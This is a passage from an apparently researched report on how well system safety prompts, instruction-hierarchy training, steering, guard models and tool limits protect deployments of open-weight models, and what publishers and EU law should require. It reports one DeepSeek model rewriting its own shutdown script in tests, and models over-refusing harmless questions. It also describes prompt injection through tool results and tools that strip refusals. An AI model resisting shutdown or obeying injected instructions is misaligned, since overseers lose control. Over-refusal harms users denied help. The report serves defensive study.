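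Critics reply that prompts are crude and inconsistent. Röttger and colleagues conclude that system prompts can change a model's safety behaviour substantially, but not consistently enough to guarantee adequate safety without over-refusal. The same prompt can help one model and do little for another, and fine-tuning can reverse its effect. A prompt can also create false confidence, because a deployer who watches the model decline a dozen obviously criminal requests may decide that it needs no other safeguard.

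Both arguments rest on good evidence, but how much each matters depends on the deployment. In an internal tool for trusted staff, users have little reason to attack the model and could lose their jobs for doing so. A tested prompt may be enough there, and over-refusal may be the bigger problem. A chatbot open to the public will attract some persistent users, who may publish whatever works. A prompt is still worth including because it reduces the number of harmful answers, but the deployer needs other safeguards as well.

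When users are minors or people in crisis, a model can cause harm without being attacked, and a wrong refusal can be as bad as a wrong answer. In XSTest's group of harmless requests for definitions, such as "What is suicide?", Llama 2 70B Chat fully refused 40% with its original safety prompt and 4% without it. Someone in crisis who gets a refusal may not ask again. A prompt can set the tone and tell the model which helplines to mention, but the deployer also needs a separate way to notice that a user is in danger and a way to connect them with a person who can help.

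Zong and colleagues found that a general safety prompt made almost no overall difference to the attacks they tested on agents with tools. Most of those attacks came through the tools. The main protection for these agents has to come from restricting what they can do.

### Zero failures in 175 tests can hide a failure rate of 1.7%

Jiang and colleagues reported that their model declined all 175 unsafe questions with Mistral's safety prompt. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁷⁵. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.7%, so the result rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates this limit.

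A service that receives 10,000 unsafe requests a month could therefore give about 170 harmful answers even after a test with no failures. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

Even that limit applies only to requests like those in the test. With the same prompt, the same model fully complied with 3.5% of XSTest's unsafe questions and 31% of the harmful questions in Zheng and colleagues' set, a difference far larger than the statistical uncertainty.

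### What the prompt would do to 1,000 unsafe requests

At the rates Röttger and colleagues measured on XSTest, 1,000 unsafe requests would get about 640 full answers without the prompt and 35 with it. The prompt would prevent about 95% of the full answers, which is a good result for a prompt of four sentences.

The figure of 35 comes from only seven answers to 200 questions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 to 70. The model would also give about 125 partial refusals without the prompt and 90 with it. Some of these still answer the request, so the number of harmful answers could be higher. The prompt would also make the model fully refuse about 96 out of 1,000 harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 8 without it.

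None of this applies to determined attackers. Each XSTest question is a single plain sentence, and Röttger and colleagues included the unsafe ones mainly to check their findings on the safe ones. Even if each attempt had only an independent 3.5% chance of getting a full answer, a user who made 20 attempts would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one.

### How to test a prompt

A deployer can measure what a prompt adds with the following procedure:

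1. Use the exact weights, chat template and settings that users will get. Print the full text that reaches the model and check that the safety prompt is in it.
2. Run every request with and without the safety prompt, and keep the rest of the system prompt the same. If the model's answers vary from run to run, repeat each request several times.
3. Include both unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them, as XSTest does. Write pairs about the product's own subject, because a general benchmark won't contain the borderline questions that a pharmacy's customers ask.
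4. Test direct conflicts, in which the user asks the model to break a rule in the system message. Mix in requests that the rules allow, as Mu and colleagues did, so that a model can't pass by rejecting everything.
5. Make some of the unsafe requests late in long conversations, and have a tester argue with each refusal. For an agent, also place unauthorised instructions in the documents and tool results that it reads.
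6. Have people read a sample of the answers, even if a language model grades the rest. Mu and colleagues gave their automated judge a list of the specific rules in each system prompt, and it agreed with human labels on 94% of 134 responses.
7. Repeat the whole test after any change to the model, the template, the system prompt or the tools.

The deployer should decide beforehand what failure rate is acceptable and set aside some test requests that nobody uses while writing the prompt. Otherwise, the prompt may end up fitted to the test.

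A deployer's decision depends on how the model behaves with and without the prompt. If the model already refuses nearly all unsafe requests without the prompt, the prompt adds little safety and may only make the model refuse harmless requests. If the prompt works on single questions but fails after ten turns of conversation, rewording it is unlikely to be enough.

### Training can give the system prompt priority

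The most direct way to fix a model that lacks an instruction hierarchy is to train it to follow one. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described doing this in 2024 with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues note that the OpenAI team disclosed little about its data and models, so others couldn't easily repeat the work.

OpenAI released a data set for this purpose, IH-Challenge, in March 2026. In each task, a higher-ranked message sets a simple rule, such as answering only "Yes" or "No", and a lower-ranked message is designed to make the model break it. A short program checks the reply, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for keeping the rule. Because the rules are easy to follow, a failure usually means the model followed the wrong message. Checking with a program also avoids the grading mistakes a language model would make. The tasks vary enough that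 no single trick, such as refusing everything, earns a high reward on all of them.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini on these tasks. The table shows some of the scores, where 1 is the best possible:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between system and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Attempts to get past an access code in the system message | 0.86 | 0.94 |
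| Mu and colleagues' handwritten tests | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding over-refusal on IH-Challenge tasks | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Chat win rate against an older model, o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The training more than halved the failures in several of these tests, including tests of conflicts that differed from the training tasks. OpenAI also put safety rules for particular kinds of request into the system prompt and tested the model on conversations like the sensitive ones ChatGPT receives. The trained model followed these rules more often without becoming less helpful overall. This is the most direct evidence that hierarchy training makes safety prompts work better. The last two rows show that the answers became less appealing in general, although OpenAI lists these results under the heading "No capability regressions".

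Only OpenAI can train GPT-5 Mini, but anyone can use the data set on an open model. The gains may differ there because OpenAI had already trained its models to follow a hierarchy.

To train open models, Mu and colleagues collected 1,850 real system prompts from public chatbots and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about ten user messages for each, half of which conflicted with the prompt. They first fine-tuned the models on about 150,000 examples of good answers to these and other conversations. Then they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In the pairs based on the prompts they had collected, GPT-4o wrote the better answers and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 the worse ones.

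The table shows the percentage of tests that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct passed at each stage. It includes GPT-4o mini, which had OpenAI's hierarchy training, for comparison.

| Test | Original | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and DPO | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten requests, some in conflict with the prompt | 47.3 | 50.6 | 66.9 | 64.4 |
| Distraction by examples of unrelated tasks | 61.9 | 29.2 | 81.0 | 48.2 |
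| Rules that the user tries to break | 54.9 | 78.7 | 83.2 | 80.2 |
| Access codes | 55.5 | 77.1 | 78.5 | 71.8 |
| Formatting rules in the system message | 66.2 | 64.3 | 83.8 | 77.0 |

An open model with 8 billion parameters overtook GPT-4o mini on all five tests. It needed both stages, because fine-tuning alone made it much easier to distract and DPO alone left it slightly worse than the original at protecting access codes. The two stages also worked on the base version of Llama 3 8B, which then passed 64.9% of the handwritten tests, compared with 38.9% after fine-tuning on ordinary chat data with generic system prompts.

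The same training recipe doesn't suit every model. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on IHEval's safety tasks. Fine-tuning followed by DPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 15.2% to 85.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning raised the score from 11.0% to 61.2%, but adding DPO lowered it to 20.7%.

Narrow training data may help explain why Geng and colleagues' training produced inconsistent gains. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights, on about 3,000 examples of conflicts and 20,000 ordinary instructions. The conflict examples included no bad answers to learn from. Mu and colleagues, who used a much wider range of rules, found such answers very useful.

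Hierarchy training is a form of fine-tuning, so it can damage a model's refusals or other abilities. A deployer who does it needs training hardware and should run the full test procedure on the retrained model.

### Amplifying the prompt while the model writes

Deployers who run the weights themselves can also strengthen a system prompt without retraining the model. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, do this by changing how the model picks each token. Their method takes the ten most probable next tokens and gives each candidate v a new score:

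score(v) = ℓ(v) + 0.05 × r(v) + 2 × [ℓ(v) − ℓ₀(v)]

Here ℓ(v) is the model's usual score for the token, on a logarithmic scale, and ℓ₀(v) is its score when a neutral placeholder replaces the system prompt. The difference in brackets is the system prompt's effect on the token's score. The usual score already includes this effect once, and the formula adds it twice more, which triples it. If the system prompt doubles the odds of "Sorry" over "Sure", tripling its effect makes those odds eight times as high. The term r(v) comes from a small added network that scores how well a token fits the system prompt. Kim and colleagues trained it on about 65,000 examples, each with a better and a worse answer.

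On IHEval's rule-following tasks, the method raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy when system and user instructions conflicted, from 12.2% to 24.2% in single-turn conversations and from 6.5% to 25.0% in multi-turn ones. The model still failed about three-quarters of the conflicts. It also took 2.18 times as long to generate each token, mainly because it had to make every prediction twice.

Mu and colleagues tried classifier-free guidance, a simpler version without the added network. It raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score on the handwritten tests from 47.3% to 57.7%, but added only 1.3 points after fine-tuning and DPO. They also had models check and edit their own answers, with mixed results.

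These methods amplify whatever the system prompt does. A safety prompt mostly makes a model more likely to refuse, so amplifying it will probably also increase over-refusal. A deployer should measure over-refusal before using these methods.

V-Steer, a method from Zeng and colleagues, changes the information the model uses from the prompt. A language model contains many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The model stores this information in a cache as lists of numbers called value vectors. V-Steer first runs the model on the whole prompt and estimates, for each head, how much the system's instruction and the user's instruction contributed to the first token of the reply. In the heads where the user's instruction contributed more, it multiplies the stored values for the system's instruction by 3.5 and those for the user's by 0.25. The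 model then generates its reply using the edited cache.

On Geng and colleagues' conflicts, this raised obedience to the system message from 6.8% to 83.5% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 14.2% to 83.2% in Llama 3.1 70B. It added only about 1% to the time per token. Zeng and colleagues also found that adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message barely changed which attention heads favoured the user, which helps explain why such emphasis has so little effect.

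V-Steer has to be told which words conflict, and in a real conversation the deployer doesn't know this in advance. Zeng and colleagues therefore tested a version that boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message. It worked about as well on the simple conflicts, where Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the system message 82.9% of the time, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 66.1% to 57.6%. This is probably because suppressing the user message also suppresses the question. With a milder setting, the model obeyed the system message in 60.6% of conflicts and scored 64.2% on MMLU, which is a better balance for most purposes.

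The results on IHEval's safety tasks were weaker. V-Steer raised Llama 3.1 8B from 15.2% to 39.1%. The whole-message version, combined with a written statement of the hierarchy, reached 75.4%, below the 85.5% from Mu and colleagues' training. When the system and user instructions agreed, steering lowered the scores on the two safety tasks by 8.6 and 7.5 points. A deployer who leaves steering on for every conversation may therefore weaken the model where it was already doing well.

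### An adapter can strengthen refusals in a fine-tuned model

The methods above help a model follow its system prompt. The Safety Direction Adapter, by Han and Takahashi, instead makes a fine-tuned model more likely to refuse. They designed it for deployers who can't retrain the public fine-tunes they use, and tested it on the models from their audit.

In its main version, the adapter uses the refusal direction between the original instruct model's average activations on harmless and harmful prompts. Han and Takahashi scale this direction to length 1 and call it v. For a weight matrix W that writes to the model's activations, the adapter adds

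ΔW = λ × v(vᵀW)

v(vᵀW) is the part of W's output that lies along v, so the adapter multiplies that part by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. Han and Takahashi set λ to 0.2 for the small models and 0.4 for the larger ones. Finding the directions for a small model takes one or two minutes on a single graphics card. A deployer can use the same adapter on other fine-tunes of that model, and can attach or remove it as a separate file.

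The table shows the average change, in points, for each group of models. The audit's safety prompt was in place throughout, so these changes are in addition to any effect it had.

| Models | Safety | Cyber | Acceptance of harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, eight models | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, four models | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, four models | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
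| Qwen3.5-27B, four models | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

For the small Llama models, the gain in safety more than made up for the average loss of 4.9 points in the audit. But acceptance of harmless requests fell in all four groups, and it fell more in the bigger models. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from a lower threshold for refusing.

Han and Takahashi also tested two alternative patches on the small Llama models. RESTA, which adds a safety vector to the weights, raised safety by 5.9 points and acceptance by 1.6, so a deployer who worries about over-refusal may prefer it. SafetyLock, which changes activations while the model runs, raised safety by 5.8 points but lowered acceptance by 13.8.

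The harmless prompts used to calculate v may explain some of the adapter's over-refusal. Han and Takahashi first used borderline requests and exam questions. When they replaced these with ordinary instructions, the adapter's effect on acceptance changed from −4.8 to +1.2 points in one model and from −4.2 to +4.5 in another. They tried this on only two models, chosen because the original adapter worked badly on them.

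The adapter may do little for an uncensored model, because if someone has removed the part of the weights' output along v, the adapter has nothing to multiply. In the larger groups, uncensored models did tend to change less than safety-focused fine-tunes.

These gains are also uncertain. Han and Takahashi calculated v from other prompts in the same benchmarks they tested on. For some groups, the measured change in safety switched sign when they used one automated judge instead of the majority of three. They used fixed prompts and didn't test attackers who adapt to the patched model.

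### Filters catch some of what the model lets through

A classifier, often called a guard model, is a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless. An input classifier checks the user's message before the chat model sees it, and an output classifier checks the reply before the user sees it. Because the output classifier works independently of the chat model, a user who has made the chat model ignore its rules must still get the reply past the classifier.

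Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested five guard models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a set containing 282 harmful responses. The guards caught between 65% and 76% of them. If a guard caught the same share of the 35 full answers in the earlier example, between 9 and 12 would remain per 1,000 unsafe requests. With the guard but no safety prompt, between about 155 and 225 would remain, so the prompt is still useful when there is a filter. The real number with both the prompt and the guard could be higher, because the requests that fool the chat model may also be harder for the guard to recognise. Feng and colleagues also found that the wording of a harmful response can mislead some guards, so a deployer should test the guard too.

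False alarms matter more in real use than in such tests, because most real replies are harmless. In a made-up example, 100 of 100,000 replies are harmful, and a guard catches 75% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The guard would flag 75 harmful replies and about 1,000 harmless ones. Blocking everything it flags would annoy many users. The deployer could instead have the chat model try again, or send the most serious cases to a person.

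A guard model also adds computation for every message it checks, and one with 8 billion parameters may be as large as the chat model. An output filter delays the reply unless the deployer checks the reply in pieces as the model writes it.

A cheaper option is to ask the chat model itself to classify the message in a separate call. Jiang and colleagues tested this with Mistral 7B Instruct on a balanced set of ordinary and adversarial prompts. The model let through 95.6% of the acceptable prompts, and 99.4% of what it let through was acceptable, which implies that it missed only about 0.6% of the unacceptable ones. This fits the earlier suggestion that the model recognises many harmful requests that it doesn't refuse.

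### Limits on tools hold whatever the model writes

To send an email, an agent writes a request to use the email tool, and the deployer's software carries it out. The software can check each request first, and unlike a system prompt, this check doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. In Chen's experiment, agents emailed outsiders after a summary left out the rule against it. An email tool that accepts only company addresses would have prevented this.

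Other limits include read-only access to a database, a cap on spending, and a person's approval before the agent deletes anything. Each has a drawback. An agent with read-only access can't correct a customer's address, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. Limits also can't stop an agent from misusing a permitted action, such as by sending a confidential file to the wrong colleague.

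Training can reduce the remaining risk. Mu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on office and banking tasks in which text from a tool contained an attacker's instructions. The original model carried out the attacker's task in 4.2% of trials. Their fine-tuning cut this to 0.9%, and direct preference optimization (DPO) cut it to zero, while the share of users' own tasks completed rose from 24.9% to 28.2%. The percentages imply 330 trials, so the true rate after DPO could still be as high as about 0.9%. The tasks were also the easiest in the benchmark, and the attacks were fixed in advance.

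### Replacing the model may gain more than repairing it

A deployer who is free to switch should compare other models before adding safeguards to a weak one. Current open models differ widely in discriminability and in how often they obey the system prompt when instructions conflict. For a deployer running a base model, its instruct version is often the easiest replacement.

Switching to a stronger model may require more expensive hardware, and a deployer who relies on a fine-tune for its knowledge of a subject could lose that knowledge. The deployer also has to test the prompt again, because its effect on the old model doesn't reliably predict its effect on the new one.

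A model's reputation is also a poor guide to how well it follows system prompts. Mu and colleagues' trained version of Llama 3.1 8B beat DeepSeek-R1, a far larger and more celebrated model, on all five of their system prompt tests. The DeepSeek template they examined puts the system message at the start of the conversation without any marker, and they suspect that the company didn't prioritize following system prompts when it developed R1. A deployer who chose R1 for its reasoning ability would have needed a separate test to discover this weakness.

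## What do publishers owe the people who deploy their models?

A publisher should at least tell deployers whether anyone trained the model to follow the system prompt over the user when the two conflict, and how well the model does this in tests. Model cards rarely include both facts. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's recent AI laws specifically require publishers to disclose them.

### Two publishers changed their advice after the same test

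When Mistral released its first instruct model in September 2023, the release page had no warning that the model lacked moderation. Röttger and colleagues sent the company some of the unsafe answers they had collected with XSTest. Shortly afterwards, Mistral added a note to the page and offered its safety prompt as a way to get a moderated version.

Röttger and colleagues summarise the note as stating that the model was intentionally unmoderated. The wording that 404 Media found in an archived copy describes the model as a quick demonstration and adds, "It does not have any moderation mechanism," but doesn't mention intention. In the model card, *Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1*, Mistral AI also invited the community to help make the model respect guardrails, so that people could use it where outputs need moderation.

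A deployer who read the note knew not to rely on the training for refusals, and the prompt prevented most of the harmful answers on XSTest. But the note came after the release, and a deployer who had already downloaded the model had no particular reason to look at the page again. Mistral also did not publish a figure for how well the prompt worked when a user argued with the model.

Meta, by contrast, released Llama 2 with a recommended safety prompt and later stopped recommending it. The change followed criticism, including an early version of Röttger and colleagues' paper, which drew attention to how many harmless questions the model refused. Without the prompt, the model refused far fewer of XSTest's safe questions.

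Each company changed a few sentences of text, not the weights, and this changed its model's behaviour for everyone who followed its advice. Publishers usually give new weights a version number, and they should give recommended system prompts one too. Otherwise, a deployer who copied the old prompt has no easy way to learn that the publisher has dropped it, or why.

### Model cards describe features more often than limits

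Google set a good example of disclosure when it stated in Gemma's early documentation that it had trained the model without system instructions. A deployer could infer that Gemma had not learned to rank a system message above a user's message.

Other developers have been less specific. Alibaba's model cards for Qwen2.5 say that the models handle varied system prompts better and that this helps with role-play and with setting conditions for a chatbot. This claim is about the system prompt's influence and doesn't cover what happens when a user objects to the conditions. Mistral's recent cards list strong adherence to system prompts but don't define it.

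In its model card for Llama 3.1, Meta tells developers not to deploy the model in isolation and to add whatever guardrails their system needs. *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) describes system-level guardrails as critical to protecting downstream deployments. Mistral AI offered deployers the nine-category text classifier that it used in its own chatbot. But deployers who chose a downloadable model to keep users' messages on their own servers may not want to send those messages to an outside service for checking.

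Some important warnings appear outside the model card. According to tech360.tv, DeepSeek reported in a *Nature* article that R1 was "relatively unsafe" without external risk controls. A business choosing a model is more likely to read the download page than *Nature*, so the warning should appear on that page too.

Model cards can also be very short. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found that the card for Thinking Machines Lab's first open-weight model, which has 975 billion parameters, was much shorter than those other American AI labs usually publish.

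Fine-tuners' model cards are just as uneven. The advice to deployers can change even within one family, such as Dolphin, a popular series of uncensored models created by Eric Hartford. In the card for *dolphin 2.2 70b*, Hartford warns that the model will readily comply with any request, even an unethical one, and advises deployers to add their own "alignment layer" before offering it as a service.

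Later Dolphin cards leave much of that job to the system prompt. *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* contains the lines "You set the system prompt. You decide the alignment." In *Dolphin X1 8B*, the publisher says that the system's owner can set rules for the model's behaviour and that "it will try its best to follow them", but also warns that without a system prompt the model may act in ways the owner doesn't want.

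Dolphin's publisher is at least open about where the rules have to come from. But a deployer can't tell from "try its best" whether the model will obey a safety rule in 95% of conflicts with the user or in 10%.

A small publisher can describe its training in one line. On the model card for OpenHermes 2.5, a 2023 fine-tune of Mistral 7B, its creator wrote that training had taught the model to use system prompts for instructions that span many turns. Mistral had said less than this about the parent model.

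### Many copies of an uncensored model come from someone other than its maker

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) maps how these models spread. The company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and had GPT-5 classify the 17,727 results. It found 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies (smaller files that run on ordinary computers), and 547 merges of uncensored models with other models.

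The number of original uncensored models is rising quickly, partly because of a tool called Heretic, which removes a model's refusals with one command. People published about 89 of these models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release in November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

At least 1,055 people and groups make uncensored models, and most of them don't distribute compressed copies. Three accounts produced 52% of all compressed copies. One of them, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but other people's copies of those models remain available.

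These counts are approximate. 10a Labs didn't have people check GPT-5's classifications, and it counted repositories (pages that hold a model's files) instead of distinct sets of weights. It also searched only Hugging Face, so it missed any models that people share elsewhere.

The main problem for deployers is that information can get lost along this supply chain. For example, 10a Labs found Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral in several applications. Mistral trained the original model and Hartford fine-tuned it. Many developers then got a packaged version through Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command. A developer who installs it that way may never see Mistral's documentation or Hartford's.

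Published metadata sometimes omits even basic facts. For 777 of the 12,360 repositories in the study, 10a Labs couldn't tell from the metadata which original model the files came from. A deployer who doesn't know the original model can't look up how it was trained. For 21% of the original uncensored models, the metadata didn't show how the maker had removed the refusals.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend uncensored models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, and their developers aren't looking for a working safety prompt. The rest could have legitimate uses, including the document-processing applications that make up 16% of the total. Dolphin models power 499 of the applications, largely because Ollama offers them by default. One well-documented test of how Dolphin follows its system prompt could therefore inform hundreds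 of projects.

### Publishers know the training, and deployers know the users

The best argument for putting duties on publishers is that only they know whether the training data contained system messages, and whether any of those messages conflicted with the user's. Outsiders can test the finished model, but if each deployer has to test it separately, they will repeat the same work, and many won't test it at all.

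Publishing weights is also irreversible. *The problem with DeepSeek*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, argues that developers must therefore look for dangerous abilities before release. Its example is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after release to be able to produce sexual images of children. The publisher's page eventually came down, but copies still circulate. A weak response to system prompts is a much less serious fault, but publishers can't repair that either in copies that people have already downloaded.

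Deployers know whether the users are nurses, children or strangers on the internet, and they decide whether the model can send emails or only write text. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports DeepSeek's view that risk depends on a model's tendencies, the resources it can use and its setting, as well as its abilities. The publisher of a general-purpose model can't anticipate every setting. Deployers can therefore use a publisher's tests to decide which models to consider, but they still have to test the finished product.

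Hobbyists complicate the argument for imposing duties on publishers. 10a Labs found that 61% of the makers of uncensored models had published only one. A hobbyist has no compliance staff and may stop publishing if the rules are burdensome. But some fine-tunes are commercial products. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, paid Dolphin's creator to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model and charges by the token for an uncensored model. A company like this can afford to test what it sells.

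Heavy duties could also reduce the benefits of openness. Deployers who run downloaded weights can keep their data private, and no supplier can change the model without telling them. The studies of how system prompts affect a model's activations all used downloadable models, because outsiders can't inspect the internals of other models. A rule that discouraged publishing weights would make it harder to learn how to improve system prompts.

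### A duty to disclose would cost little

A modest duty would require publishers to disclose three things:

- whether the training included system messages, and whether it included conflicts in which the model had to follow the system message over the user
- the model's score on a named, public conflict test, with the chat template and settings used
- for a fine-tune, the parent's score on the same test and any system prompt used in the training

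The first item would have saved early users of several models much guesswork. The second would give deployers a number to compare. If Meta had put a score like the one Llama 3.1 8B got in Geng and colleagues' test on the model's download page, few deployers would have expected the model to keep a formatting rule when a user asked for the opposite. Deployers would also have had reason to test their safety rules in the same way.

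The third item matters because a fine-tuner can unknowingly damage what the parent model learned. The training prompt belongs on the list because Lyu and colleagues found that a safety prompt used throughout fine-tuning can later make a model less safe.

Publishers should be able to afford this duty, since anyone with the hardware to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model can run a conflict test like Geng and colleagues' on both the fine-tune and its parent in well under a day. Fine-tuners often don't know how the original developer trained the parent, but they can write "unknown" and still report the scores.

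A more serious objection is that the numbers could mislead people. Benchmarks rank models differently, so a publisher could report only the most flattering one. Publishers can also train on a public test until the score no longer reflects how the model handles other conflicts. Naming a small set of standard tests would make it harder to pick a flattering one, and regularly replacing the prompts would make it harder to train on them. Even then, a good score on formatting conflicts wouldn't prove that the model will follow a safety prompt when a user wants something dangerous.

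Disclosure also has to reach the deployer. Sites such as Hugging Face and Ollama could ask for these facts in a standard form and copy the answers to every compressed version. Deployers who saw a blank field would know they need to run the test themselves. This approach would work better than pursuing thousands of hobbyists, because a few sites and accounts handle most of the distribution.

### A duty to train every model would go too far

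A stronger duty would require publishers to train system-message priority into their models. There is a reasonable case for this because many deployers can't train a model themselves, and one round of training by the publisher would help all of them. Mu and colleagues showed that even an 8-billion-parameter model can improve a lot, and OpenAI has published training data that anyone can use.

But applying this duty to everyone would ban useful models, including the base models that researchers and fine-tuners need. Someone who runs a model privately on a laptop is both the deployer and the user, and may want the latest message to override earlier ones.

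The training can also fail or have side effects, as the mixed results for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5 Mini showed. A law that required the training could make some models worse, and one that required a particular result could be impossible for a small publisher to meet. Later fine-tuning could also undo the training.

The stronger duty makes more sense when a publisher promotes a model for customer-facing products or advertises that it adheres to system prompts. Deployers will reasonably take "strong adherence" to mean that the model keeps following the system prompt when a user objects. A publisher that uses the phrase should have trained the model to do that and should publish the test results. Other publishers could meet the disclosure duty by stating that they didn't train or test for it.

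### Release policies focus on dangers to the public

Two companies explained in 2026 how they decide whether to publish weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) proposes considering both whether the model is safe and whether the surrounding ecosystem is ready for it. Readiness includes whether organisations can fix weaknesses in their software before attackers use a new model to find them.

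Thinking Machines ran its own safety tests on its Inkling models, along with a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst they could do. It also hired four outside organisations. One looked for general misuse, and another tested how the models treat vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or with eating disorders. The other two examined weapons and hacking, and behaviour that could lead to loss of human control. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. For more dangerous models, it favours widening access in stages, for example starting with monitored access through its own servers.

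DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on 3 December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

| Tier | How the model compares in that risk area | Can DeepSeek publish the weights? |
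|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Yes, after the ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Only with further analysis, safeguards and approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

The policy's status is unclear. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), reports that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website by 4 December. Its account relies on copies that other people had saved.

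Before publishing any model, DeepSeek would test it without the safeguards of its online service. This is the most relevant part for deployers, because those safeguards stay on DeepSeek's servers when someone downloads the weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. A deployer who downloads the weights and adds no safeguards should plan for the 40% rate.

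The same reasoning applies to a safety prompt. Anyone who runs the model can delete the prompt, so a publisher deciding whether the model is safe to release to the public should test it without one. A deployer's users normally can't delete the prompt, so for deployers the publisher should report results both with and without the recommended prompt.

In *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a report for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, 程 (2026) lists what DeepSeek promised to put in its model cards and technical reports, including each model's intended uses and known limitations, a description of the training data and a summary of the safety evaluations. DeepSeek would publish a card with every release, partly to give deployers the information they need to use the model safely. The list has no separate entry for system prompts, but a poor score in a conflict test would fit under known limitations.

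For L2 models, DeepSeek would also prefer safeguards that keep working after release. Training does this better than a recommended prompt, though fine-tuning can weaken its effect.

Both companies compare a new model with those already available, which is a sensible way to judge whether releasing it makes the world more dangerous. But the comparison becomes less strict over time, because once one company publishes an unusually dangerous model, similar models from its rivals no longer look like much of an increase in risk. The comparison also isn't designed to help someone choose a model for a children's tutor, since a model that adds no new danger to the public can still break the tutor's rules as soon as a child asks it to.

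### EU law requires documentation, but exempts many open models

The EU's AI Act uses some of the same terms differently. In the Act, a "deployer" is someone who uses an AI system in their work. A company that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model and offers it under its own name is usually the "provider" of that system and has a provider's duties. The developer that published the model is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model".

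Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the format of inputs and outputs, the licence and information about the training data. It doesn't mention system prompts or instruction hierarchies. A model's failure to follow the system prompt is arguably a limitation that the provider must document, but the Act doesn't say so explicitly.

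Many publishers of downloadable models don't have to supply this documentation. The Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence if the publisher makes the weights public, along with information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of those models must also carry out adversarial testing and reduce the risks they find.

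Deployers who download weights have the greatest need for documentation, because no provider's safeguards stand between their product and the user. Yet the Act exempts the publishers of those weights, on the condition that they publish information on the model's use. That condition could close part of this gap if regulators read it to include how the model handles system prompts.

Fine-tuners rarely take on a model provider's duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a given model, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a fine-tuner would reach the threshold at about 5 trillion. Mu and colleagues used about 150,000 examples in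 their first stage. Assuming 1,000 tokens each, that is 150 million tokens, or less than one thirty-thousandth of the threshold. Removing a model's refusals with a tool like Heretic also uses far less computing power than the threshold.

Under the Act, the duties of a company that offers a chatbot depend on how the chatbot is used. For most chatbots, the company only has to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI. The Act therefore has no rule about whether the model behind an ordinary shopping assistant obeys the system prompt.

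Much stricter rules cover "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and make it resistant to manipulation. A safety prompt could count as one of the risk controls if tests show it works, but it would be hard to defend as the only control if users could override it. The Act originally scheduled most of these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like these.

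A system prompt can affect which rules apply. If a company uses one to make a general chatbot rank job applicants, the company has given the system a high-risk purpose and may have to meet the provider's duties for it.

### Under the new product liability rules, a disclaimer isn't enough

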